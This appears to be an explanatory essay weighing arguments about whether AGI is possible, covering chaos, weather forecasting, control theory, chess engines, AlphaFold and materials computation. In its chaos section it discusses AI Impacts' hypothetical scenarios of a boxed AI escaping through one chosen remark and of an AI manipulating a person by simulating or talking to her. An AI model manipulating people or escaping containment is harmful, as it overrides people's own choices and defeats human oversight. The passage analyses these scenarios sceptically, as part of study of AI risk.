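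Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem and conclude from it that the capacity to represent a function is not the bottleneck. They correctly object that it shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data will find it.

They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function and a bounded range of inputs, whereas the situations people face are open and shifting. This objection is less convincing. What a person says depends on what happened earlier, but a model's input can include those earlier events, as a language model's input includes the conversation so far. The rule that maps a history to a response can then stay the same while the responses change. Landgrebe and Smith hold that fixed physical laws govern the brain, so they can hardly deny that some stable rule exists. Their case depends on whether anyone can find a usable version of it.

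Another reply is that a computer could simulate the brain directly. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, such a computer could in principle simulate it.

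Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics rather than a theorem, and that simulation requires equations and a starting state that nobody has. Simulating a brain would require specifying the quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. They claim that we can never get the equations and starting state for a complex system, but not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we had them.

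This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, which few AI researchers are trying to do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader points out that scientists still can't model the behaviour of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, although they have mapped all the connections between them.

Landgrebe and Smith's last answer to Deutsch weakens their case. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only one possible course of events. But a person can't predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of her brain that received the same information would deal with the world about as well as she does, and so would meet their definition of AGI.

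### Other routes to the same ability

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends mostly on the premise that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to build an AGI. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, makes this premise one of his main targets in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He reconstructs the book's argument in eight steps, from the claim that AI means modelling the functions of the brain to the conclusion that there will be no Singularity, and then asks why an AGI would have to work as the brain does.

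Rapaport says that one system *simulates* another if it produces the same results by any method, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same steps. A calculator and a child with a pencil can both multiply 38 by 47, but only the child writes down a row for each digit and carries the tens. Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers want only the results, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that we still don't understand feathers but we can fly. There is also no generic brain to emulate, only particular people's brains. People vary widely in ability, and an AGI need only fall somewhere within the human range.

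Landgrebe and Smith infer that human behaviour requires the entire system to function, because intoxication and psychiatric illness show that even a partial disturbance of the brain damages behaviour. This shows that a brain needs all its parts, but not that a machine built differently needs a counterpart to each of them. A petrol engine runs badly without one of its spark plugs, but an electric motor doesn't need spark plugs at all.

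Landgrebe and Smith also accept that partial models of complex systems exist and run on computers. Their example is the language model, which they say models mostly correct syntax. To rule out AGI, they would therefore have to show that no combination of partial models could reach the human range. They could still be right that current models fall short, but that would not show that AGI is mathematically impossible.

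Rapaport's other main objection is that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that nobody ever could. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but support only the weaker one. They say success would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith also offer no proof like the one for the halting problem. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but established laws of physics rule out such a machine, whereas no law rules out modelling a complex system well enough for some purpose.

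Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect emulation. This may be unfair, because they have since denied that perfection plays any part in their argument. They say that nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot in a situation that is new to it. But this reply doesn't support the claim that emulation is the only route, and it moves the argument back towards what we can't do at present.

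Simon comes to a similar conclusion by distinguishing between a particular thing and a type of thing. We can build models that behave like hurricanes in general, even though nobody can build one that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, an AGI would need only to be another system with human-level intelligence, and would not have to predict what you or I will say next Tuesday. Simon grants that someone still has to show that this is possible, and that Landgrebe and Smith's objection is more serious for people who hope to upload their own minds.

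The argument may also be less comforting than Landgrebe and Smith intend. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer found the book's conclusions very strong for its premises, and pointed out that people constantly build things they don't understand. Engineers, for example, train a neural network without first writing down a theory of what it will do. The reviewer suggests that if intelligent machines are possible but too complex to predict, the argument counts against AI *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Nobody could formally guarantee that such a machine was safe.

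### Test scores as evidence

In the 2026 restatement, Landgrebe and Smith also respond to people who cite AI models' rising scores on standard tests. They argue that many of these scores are inflated by *contamination*, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. They cite research in which some commercial models, shown multiple-choice questions with a wrong option hidden, could guess the hidden option. This is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions.

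Their main example is SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real faults in open-source software and then runs the software's own tests on the result. The best systems scored close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

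Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject working code lower it. The audit supports Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the scores are unreliable, but it does not show how far, or even in which direction, the total was wrong. They also cite SWE-bench Pro, a later test designed to limit contamination, on which leading models scored only about 23% when it came out. As they acknowledge, its tasks were deliberately longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

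Contamination is a much weaker explanation for the scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. According to a later report, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September on the standard set-up. These scores are for the "semi-private" games, which the foundation does not publish. A company's servers receive the games when its model plays them, so a leak is not impossible. But the games weren't on the web for a model to absorb by accident, as the SWE-bench solutions were.

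Developers may have trained their models on similar games, in which case the scores would exaggerate how well the models handle other kinds of new problem. Landgrebe and Smith would see this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Still, a model that practises on some games and then wins at others has learned something that transfers.

None of this refutes the claim that AGI is impossible. The games have fixed rules, so Landgrebe and Smith can class them as logic systems and say that success at them is no evidence about complex systems. But they also predict that tests built from unseen, constantly renewed material will show that machines can't handle sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long sentence is new and language models routinely answer them. If they mean new kinds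 of problem, the ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against them, although that test isn't constantly renewed.

Landgrebe and Smith say that faults in benchmarks weaken the case for machine intelligence without proving it impossible. They are less consistent about what better tests could show. They expect tests that resist optimisation to prove them right, yet they are also confident that nobody can design a test that detects reliable performance in changing conditions without the test becoming a target for optimisation. If so, a high score could never be evidence against their view, and it is hard to see why a low score should be evidence for it.

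## Pinball and weather as limits on prediction

Chaos has the most exact theory of the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith ascribe to complex systems. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, a property called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Nobody can measure a starting state perfectly, so even with perfect equations and unlimited computing power, every forecast of a chaotic system has a *prediction horizon*, beyond which its errors are too large for it to be useful.

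AI Impacts illustrates the limits on prediction by comparing three games. Almost any child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. At chess, machines have shown that it was possible to play much better than the best humans. Pinball, on this account, leaves little room to improve on human play, because no intelligence can plan through more than a few bounces.

### Twelve bounces

The calculation behind this claim uses a simplified table. Three discs, each 2 cm in radius, stand 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed.

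Two balls approach a disc on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it where its edge faces slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disc's radius, and reflection doubles the difference. After crossing the gap *L* to the next disc, the balls are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With *L* = 5 cm and *R* = 2 cm, that is 5*d*, so their separation grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

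Suppose a forecaster measures a ball's position to within 10^-10 m, about the width of an atom. Her error grows fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so she may predict that the ball will hit a disc in the centre when it actually misses.

A camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about six pinball bounces. One accurate to the width of an atom is 10,000 times more precise but allows a forecast of only about 12. Forecasting a thirteenth bounce would take a starting measurement five times finer than that, and a fourteenth would take one 25 times finer. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, meaning that multiplying the precision only adds to how far ahead one can predict.

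Heat and quantum mechanics limit how precise the measurements can be. The ball and discs consist of atoms in constant thermal motion. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that nobody could track this motion in detail without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, because anyone who could would be able to sort fast molecules from slow ones and create a temperature difference without doing work. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also sets a limit, since measuring an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less exact, but this limit is very small for something as heavy as a pinball. The position of an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could in principle be measured to within roughly 10^-17 m, which would be enough to predict about 22 bounces.

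The figure of 12 bounces is therefore more a practical limit than a law of nature, but the argument still holds, because measuring with ten million times atomic precision would let someone predict only ten more bounces.

How much a prediction horizon matters depends on how quickly errors grow. Convection in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors in forecasting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Chaos this slow does not interfere with a forecast for the next century.

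### The two-week limit

Weather forecasts have a much shorter horizon, traditionally about two weeks. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and they extrapolated the two-week limit from that. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurement could never extend the horizon much.

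Lorenz's reason was that smaller errors grow faster. Suppose an error the size of a storm takes a week to ruin the forecast for a continent. An error half that size takes half a week to become storm-sized, and an error a quarter the size of a storm takes a quarter of a week to double. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never exceeds 14, however small the first error was. In pinball, by contrast, each fivefold improvement in measurement lets us predict one more bounce, at least until measurement reaches a physical limit.

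Later estimates are a little longer. One research group found that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Detailed simulations gave about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

Machine learning has so far improved forecasts mostly within the old limit. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from reconstructions of past weather and does not solve the equations of air flow. DeepMind reported that it beat the best conventional single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, up to ten days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own machine-learning model alongside its conventional one since February 2025.

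### Testing the limit with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to test whether the atmosphere itself is predictable for longer. For 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they searched for the starting state that would have produced the best forecast. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, worked out which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process. This is much like training a neural network, except that they adjusted the starting weather and kept the network fixed.

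Adjusting the starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The adjustments were about as large as the errors that such weather reconstructions normally contain. In 61 of the cases, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather instead of 14. Those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, and were still detectably better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days. A strict two-week limit should rule this out, so Vonich and Hakim suggested that the fast growth of small errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

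However, the method needs the following weeks' weather to find the right start, so no forecaster could have used it at the time. Each start also contains millions of adjustable numbers, which can compensate for GraphCast's own faults as well as for errors in the recorded weather. In a test of this, the adjusted starts reduced GraphCast's error at day four by 62%, but reduced the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by 21%. GraphCast also works on a grid of one degree, roughly 110 km at the equator, and doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends, so its results are weak evidence about whether small-scale weather matters.

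Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting weather unchanged for 36 dates in 2017 and instead adjusted GraphCast, again with hindsight. The forecasts improved by about as much as they had from adjusting the starting weather. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004% as many as GraphCast has, cut the error at day ten by 71%. A model with a little freedom to adjust can evidently match past weather easily.

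Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting weather only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this check, the adjusted starting weather reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. They say these results make them less certain of their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts. It is still unknown whether the true limit on weather prediction is nearer two weeks or four.

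Historical averages are still useful beyond the prediction horizon, although Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves shift unpredictably. A post on Astral Codex Ten notes that six-day forecasts have improved greatly since 1990, and that we can predict some broad features of the climate, such as a strong El Niño, six months ahead. It accepts that some barrier to prediction exists, but says it is unclear whether the barrier is close to our present abilities or "light-years beyond".

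### Correcting errors as they grow

A forecaster makes a prediction and waits, while a controller can measure again and act. Suppose an error of 1 mm doubles at every step. After ten steps without correction, it grows to 1,024 mm, or about a metre. If a controller measures the position at every step and pushes it back to within 1 mm of its target, the error never exceeds 2 mm, however long the process lasts. If the measurement and the push are each off by 1 mm, the error never exceeds 4 mm.

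The data-rate theorem, an exact result in control theory, implies that a controller needs just over one bit of information per step to contain an error that doubles at every step. A forecaster who wants to be accurate to 1 mm after ten steps must know the starting position to about a thousandth of a millimetre, which takes ten more bits than knowing it to 1 mm. Over ten steps, the two need about the same amount of information, but the forecaster needs all of it at the start, when it is hardest to get.

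This is why people can balance a broom on one hand without being able to say which way it would fall. Fusion reactors confine turbulent plasma with magnets that respond within a fraction of a millisecond. Sometimes control needs no measurement, as when a rigid pendulum stands upside down because its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

Sensitivity can even help a controller, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA sent an ageing spacecraft to a comet on very little fuel, using small burns and repeated passes by the Moon. This worked because the engineers could forecast the orbit well from one burn to the next.

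According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires inputs of the same kind as the disturbances, delivered faster than the errors grow. If errors double every second and a correction takes ten seconds to arrive, a one-millimetre error grows to about a metre before the controller can correct it. Feedback also cannot undo an irreversible step, such as losing a pinball between the flippers.

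A controller that knows exactly which correction is needed still can't apply it without an actuator. Cloud seeding influences the weather slightly, but nobody has a machine strong enough to push a hurricane off course. A small push in the right place weeks in advance might do it, but finding that place would require a forecast that chaos rules out. AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust the inputs daily as new uncertainties grew.

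### Plans that avoid the unpredictable

Critics of the pinball argument object that good players rarely let the ball bounce between the discs. They trap it on a flipper, let it settle, and shoot it up a ramp that brings it back. The 12-bounce limit on prediction is therefore very weak evidence of the highest possible score. AI Impacts accepts that a machine could outplay people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

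The same applies outside games. A builder who can't know which winter will bring the worst storm can still make a roof that survives any likely storm. A plan that depends on winning 12 coin flips has a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding, while a plan with three steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds 73% of the time. A capable agent would choose the second plan and look for a way to retry each step. AI Impacts' story of a boxed AI that causes disaster through one well-chosen remark relies on a plan of the first kind, so chaos is a good reason to dismiss that story but a much weaker reason to dismiss an agent that makes robust plans.

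Simon's point against Landgrebe and Smith, that people cope with imperfect models, applies here too. People have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon despite living in the same chaotic world. Chaos would keep a superintelligence close to our level only if people had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. Nobody has shown this, and continued scientific progress suggests that it is false.

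Still, a planner can avoid relying on unpredictable events only if some plan doesn't depend on them. The hardest cases are those where the outcome depends on one person's decision. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. A forecaster could not have averaged over many such decisions, and a mistake might have been impossible to correct.

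### How predictable is a person?

It is uncertain whether chaos in the brain makes such decisions unpredictable. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* reports that the strongest evidence of chaos in the nervous system comes from single cells, such as the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which can switch between resting, regular firing and unpredictable bursts. AI Impacts describes connected neurons from guinea pigs in which uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In whole brains, the evidence for chaos is clear mainly during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic or merely noisy.

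AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in the ways the brain is chaotic. It infers that an AI could not manipulate someone by testing thousands of remarks on a simulation of her and choosing the one that works. It adds that an AI would need to make precise microscopic changes inside a brain more than once a second to control it completely.

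This is a strong case against perfect prediction, but a weaker one against predicting decisions. Two copies of a brain might soon differ in every detail of their firing and still both refuse to sell a house for one pound. Errors at one scale can average out at the next, as AI Impacts acknowledges. In one experiment it cites, activity in a rabbit's smell centre was normally chaotic but became regular when the rabbit detected a smell it had learned. Chaos probably matters most for close decisions, where a small difference in mood or attention could change the outcome.

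An agent that depends on decisions that could go either way can sometimes improve its odds by asking more people. If each person has an independent 30% chance of agreeing, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will agree. If only one particular person can agree, the agent can't improve on her 30% by simulating her better. It might improve on it by talking to her, because her replies give it feedback on what it has said. AI Impacts suspects that the limit on persuasion is fairly low, but says it has not yet made the obvious check of how far the most effective human brainwashing goes.

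Uncertainty about individual decisions also makes larger forecasts uncertain. The Astral Codex Ten post gives the example of whether rhinovirus colds will become half as common. That may depend on whether people start using nasal sprays, which we could not predict just by knowing more about viruses.

### Data that nobody collected

A forecaster can also fail because her data lack the relevant facts. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue that this problem limits machines as much as people, because computing power can't supply facts that nobody recorded.

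In an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, Trump's true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those who do, at least among people of similar age, education and so on. Dominitz and Manski think this assumption is rarely credible, and prefer weaker ones. For example, if we assume that Trump's support among people who didn't respond was within five points of his support among those who did, that assumption alone narrows the range to between 49.5% and 59.3%.

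The same difficulty arises whenever someone has to choose between actions, because nobody can see the results of the action not taken. If a patient takes one drug, we can't observe what another would have done for her. Random assignment solves this in an ideal trial, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take the drug they were given.

Suppose an established drug cures 50% of patients. In a trial of a new drug on 100 patients, 48 recover, 32 don't, and 20 disappear. The new drug's cure rate is between 48% and 68%. A cautious doctor who compares the worst cases will choose the old drug, because 50% is better than 48%. A doctor who wants to minimize her largest possible mistake will choose the new one, since it can be at most 2 points worse but might be 18 points better. Decision theorists accept both rules as reasonable, and a faster computer would not show which is right.

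Dominitz and Manski say that machine-learning researchers mostly handle missing data as statisticians do, by assuming it is missing at random. They see no sign that the current kind of AI will do better than people, but they don't rule out that some future system will find an approach nobody can now imagine.

Their mathematics is sound, but the widest ranges exaggerate how little people know in practice. A 2018 study of 4,221 state-level American polls, which they discuss, found a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the pollsters' stated margins implied but far smaller than 98 points. Past elections had given pollsters some reason to think that non-respondents are not very different from respondents, and a system with more background knowledge might have better reasons for its assumptions than pollsters do.

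An agent can also collect new data, and Dominitz and Manski agree that a different kind of data can solve the problem. They suggest following up with people who didn't respond to a poll, and using official records for people who won't state their income. A machine that had to choose between the two drugs could start by calling the 20 missing patients.

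## Chess, protein structure and materials as tests of worst-case hardness

Some problems are hard even with complete information. Chess players can see the whole board and know every rule, so only a lack of computation keeps them from playing perfectly. The shape of a protein and the properties of a crystal follow from physical laws known for about a century, and the main obstacle to predicting them is often the computation needed to apply those laws. Theorists have proved that some general version of each of these problems is intractable. Machines now play chess far better than people do and predict the shapes of most natural proteins well, but they still can't reliably calculate a basic property of crystals.

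### Chess on boards of any size

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an *n* × *n* board, with more pieces as the board grows. They proved that any method of deciding, for every position, whether White can force a win takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. This result is stronger than NP-hardness because it holds whether or not P equals NP. It depends on leaving out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If a similar rule limits the length of games on larger boards, the problem is probably still intractable, but nobody has proved it.

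Chess becomes much harder to solve as the board grows. Kirill Kryukov has solved it on a 3 × 3 board, which has about 55 million legal positions, and on a 3 × 4 board, which has about 167 billion, or 3,000 times as many. The ordinary board has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. The Stockfish team says its program can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At that speed, it would take about 3 × 10^28 years to visit each position once.

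But an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In principle, a table could list the right move for every position, and perfect play would then take one look-up per move. Such tables exist for all endings with up to seven pieces. Nobody has come close to building one for the whole game, and nobody knows for certain whether perfect play leads to a draw.

Fraenkel pointed out in a later article that a huge number of possibilities doesn't make a game hard, and he used nim as an example. In nim, two players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. Even a moderate-sized game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but it has a simple winning method. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle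 column has an odd number of 1s, and taking two matches from the heap of 3 corrects it. Fraenkel asks whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. His theorem with Lichtenstein rules out a fast method that works for all board sizes, but it doesn't rule out one that works only on the standard 64 squares.

### How engines avoid perfect play

A chess engine looks a limited number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards on the assumption that both sides choose well. Suppose the opponent's best reply to move A leaves the engine slightly ahead. If the engine then finds a reply to move B that wins the engine's queen, it can drop B without examining the other replies, because the opponent would never allow B to turn out better than that. With 35 legal moves in each position, there are about 2.3 trillion ways to play the next eight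 moves, counting both sides. An engine that always tried the best move first would have to examine only about three million of them.

This saving still leaves exponential growth, so the engine has to stop searching long before the game ends, and its strength depends on how well it judges unfinished positions. Early versions of Stockfish judged them with handwritten rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero then beat it with a neural network that had learned to judge positions. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish adopted its own small network in version 12, trained to predict the score the old rules would give after a search of moderate depth. A single evaluation now gives some of the benefit of looking several moves ahead, and the paper compares the network to a "search depth multiplier". The network was about twice as slow as the old rules, but its better judgement more than made up for this.

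One move changes only a few squares, so the program updates only the part of the network's calculation that depends on them. This is far faster than redoing the whole calculation for every position. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) explains that it lets an engine evaluate millions of positions during a search.

*PAWN* (2026) puts the first Stockfish at 2747 on the Elo scale of playing strength and Stockfish 18 at 3692. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Carlsen still led the list for December 2026, but with 2804, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). A player rated 400 points higher should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points higher should score 100. Carlsen, rated almost 900 points below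 Stockfish 18, should therefore score less than one point in 100 games against it.

The exact rating gap between chess engines and humans means little, because engines earn their ratings by playing other engines, and the numbers depend on which ones take part. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for versions of chess with shuffled starting positions. Engines are undoubtedly stronger, though, and the Stockfish team says its program beats any human even on old or cheap hardware.

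Even the best engines don't play perfectly. The Stockfish team tests a new version against an older one in pairs of games, with the two programs playing the same opening twice and swapping colours. A perfect player can never lose such a pair, because it gets at least the correct result from each side of the opening. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, wins more than three times as many pairs against version 18 as it loses, so both versions lose some. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found errors by giving an engine's network positions that should have matching scores, such as a position and its mirror image, and looking for differences. These errors matter little against a human opponent, who makes far more of them.

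### Folding on a grid

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and what a protein does in a cell depends on the shape its chain folds into. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Biologists have long assumed that a protein usually settles into the shape with the lowest energy, so one way to predict a protein's shape is to search for the one with the lowest energy.

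Theorists study a simplified version of protein folding in which each unit of the chain either repels or attracts water and sits on a point of a grid. The best shape has the most pairs of water-repelling units that are next to each other on the grid but not in the chain. For example, a chain of four units with water-repelling ends has no such pairs when it is straight, but has one when it bends around three sides of a square. In 1993 Fraenkel proved that finding the best shape in a related model is NP-hard. In 1998 two groups proved the same for this model, one on a flat grid and the other on a cubic grid.

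A fast method can guarantee at least three-eighths of the largest possible number of contacts on the cubic grid. This guarantee about energy is little use to a biologist who needs the protein's shape, because a fold that meets it may look nothing like the real one.

The proofs cover every possible sequence, including those that no living thing has ever produced. Natural proteins are an unusual subset, and most of them fold in anywhere from a fraction of a millisecond to a few minutes. A cell presumably can't solve NP-hard problems quickly any more than a computer can. If the lowest-energy shape of a sequence were extremely hard to find, the protein would probably never reach it, and evolution would have favoured other sequences. Biologists want to predict the shapes that evolved proteins actually take, and they have a great deal of data to help them.

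### How AlphaFold predicts natural proteins

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2020) uses evidence from evolution. Most human proteins have relatives in other species, with slightly different sequences. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. AlphaFold 2 collects these related sequences, and its neural network estimates how each pair of positions is related, places the atoms accordingly, and repeats the process on its own output several times. It learned to do this from about 170,000 structures determined in laboratories.

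In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures before the experimental results are public, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the main chain, less than the width of an atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In a test on 428 protein structures, it placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of the right position about 76% of the time. By the 2024 round of CASP, the leading methods rarely got the overall fold of a single protein unit wrong, but they had much more trouble with RNA and with antibodies attached to their targets.

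AlphaFold 2's failures follow from how it works. It becomes much less accurate when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and in a 2022 test AlphaFold 2 nearly always predicted only one of them. About a third of the amino acids in human proteins are in regions with no fixed shape, so there is no single correct structure to predict. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 10% of the positions AlphaFold 2 predicted with its highest confidence were substantially wrong.

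Deliberately chosen inputs can also expose gaps in what the models have learned. In 2025 researchers took proteins that bind a known molecule and replaced the amino acids lining the binding pocket with ones that should no longer hold it. AlphaFold 3 and similar models often put the molecule in the pocket anyway, which suggests that they had partly learned which molecules go with which proteins without learning the physics. This matters for drug design, because a new drug may be unlike anything in the training data.

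Protein designers can avoid many of the hard cases because any sequence that folds into the shape they want will usually do, and they can discard designs whose shape is difficult to predict. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has used this approach to make many working proteins unlike any in nature.

### The cost of 28 electrons

Prediction has been less successful in materials science. A computational physicist writing on a forum about AI risk illustrated the difficulty of exact prediction with the *band gap*, a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors depend on it. The physicist wrote that no current method is guaranteed to calculate the band gap of any given crystal to within 1% in a practical amount of time.

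In principle, the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives the answer. But electrons repel one another, so a calculation can't treat them one at a time. It has to assign a number to every combination of positions they could occupy. If we divide space into ten steps in each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million combinations, and the 28 electrons in one sodium and one chlorine atom of table salt have 10^84. Storing one number per atom would take about 10,000 times as many atoms as the observable universe contains.

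Physicists usually avoid this with density functional theory (DFT), which replaces all those combinations with the density of electrons at each point. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. The theory is exact in principle, but one term, which describes how electrons avoid one another, has no known usable formula. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. It is fast, but often gives band gaps less than half the true value. For silicon it gives about 0.5 electronvolts, while the measured gap is about 1.2.

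A more accurate method, GW, calculates the interactions between electrons in more detail. The physicist compared the two with a rough calculation, in which LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer with 128 processor cores. LDA's computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons and GW's with the fourth power.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
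| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, so complexity theorists would call both feasible. The running time of newer versions of GW grows more slowly, but a polynomial running time can still be too long in practice. GW also isn't accurate enough. In the comparison that the physicist cites, even its full version was wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

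Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that a fast and exact way to compute the missing term of DFT for every system of electrons would also solve a class of problems called QMA, the hardest of which researchers expect even quantum computers can't solve quickly. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and two colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every infinite quantum system whether there is a gap above the lowest energy. Their proof relies on an artificial material whose interactions encode a running computer program. No known crystal is like this, so the proof doesn't show that the gaps of real crystals are hard to compute.

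Experiments are also necessary because a calculation describes an ideal crystal, whereas a real piece of silicon contains impurities, and its band gap varies with temperature and pressure. Someone who could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly would still have to measure the sample.

Rough calculations are still useful for deciding what to measure. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate materials. A fast method could rule out 900 of them, and a slower one could rule out 90 of the remaining 100, leaving ten for the company to make and test. The approximations may wrongly reject a few good candidates, but the company needs only one that works.

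### What machine learning has changed

The physicist thought machine learning had mostly made these calculations faster, because the models were trained on DFT results and so couldn't be more accurate than DFT. This remains largely true for band gaps. On a standard benchmark of about 106,000 crystals, the best models predict the DFT gap to within about 0.16 electronvolts on average, in a tiny fraction of the time DFT takes. But DFT gaps are usually too small, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would have the same error.

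The physicist also allowed that researchers might find a better version of the missing term itself. In 2025 a Microsoft team trained one, called Skala, on far more accurate calculations for small molecules. The team reported errors of about one kilocalorie per mole in the energy needed to pull such molecules apart, which is roughly the accuracy chemists want. Skala improves accuracy as well as speed, but the improvement applies to molecular energies and doesn't settle the band gap problem.

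Other models propose new materials. Microsoft's MatterGen proposed crystals intended to have a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of them and measured 169. This is impressive for a material chosen by a computer, but an engineer who needed 190 would have had to try again. In the discussion below *10 quick takes about AGI*, a commenter observes that machine learning already reduces the number of experiments needed in drug and materials research, and asks how low that number has to go. In this work, going from 1,000 experiments to ten matters much more than going from ten to none.

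### When typical instances are hard

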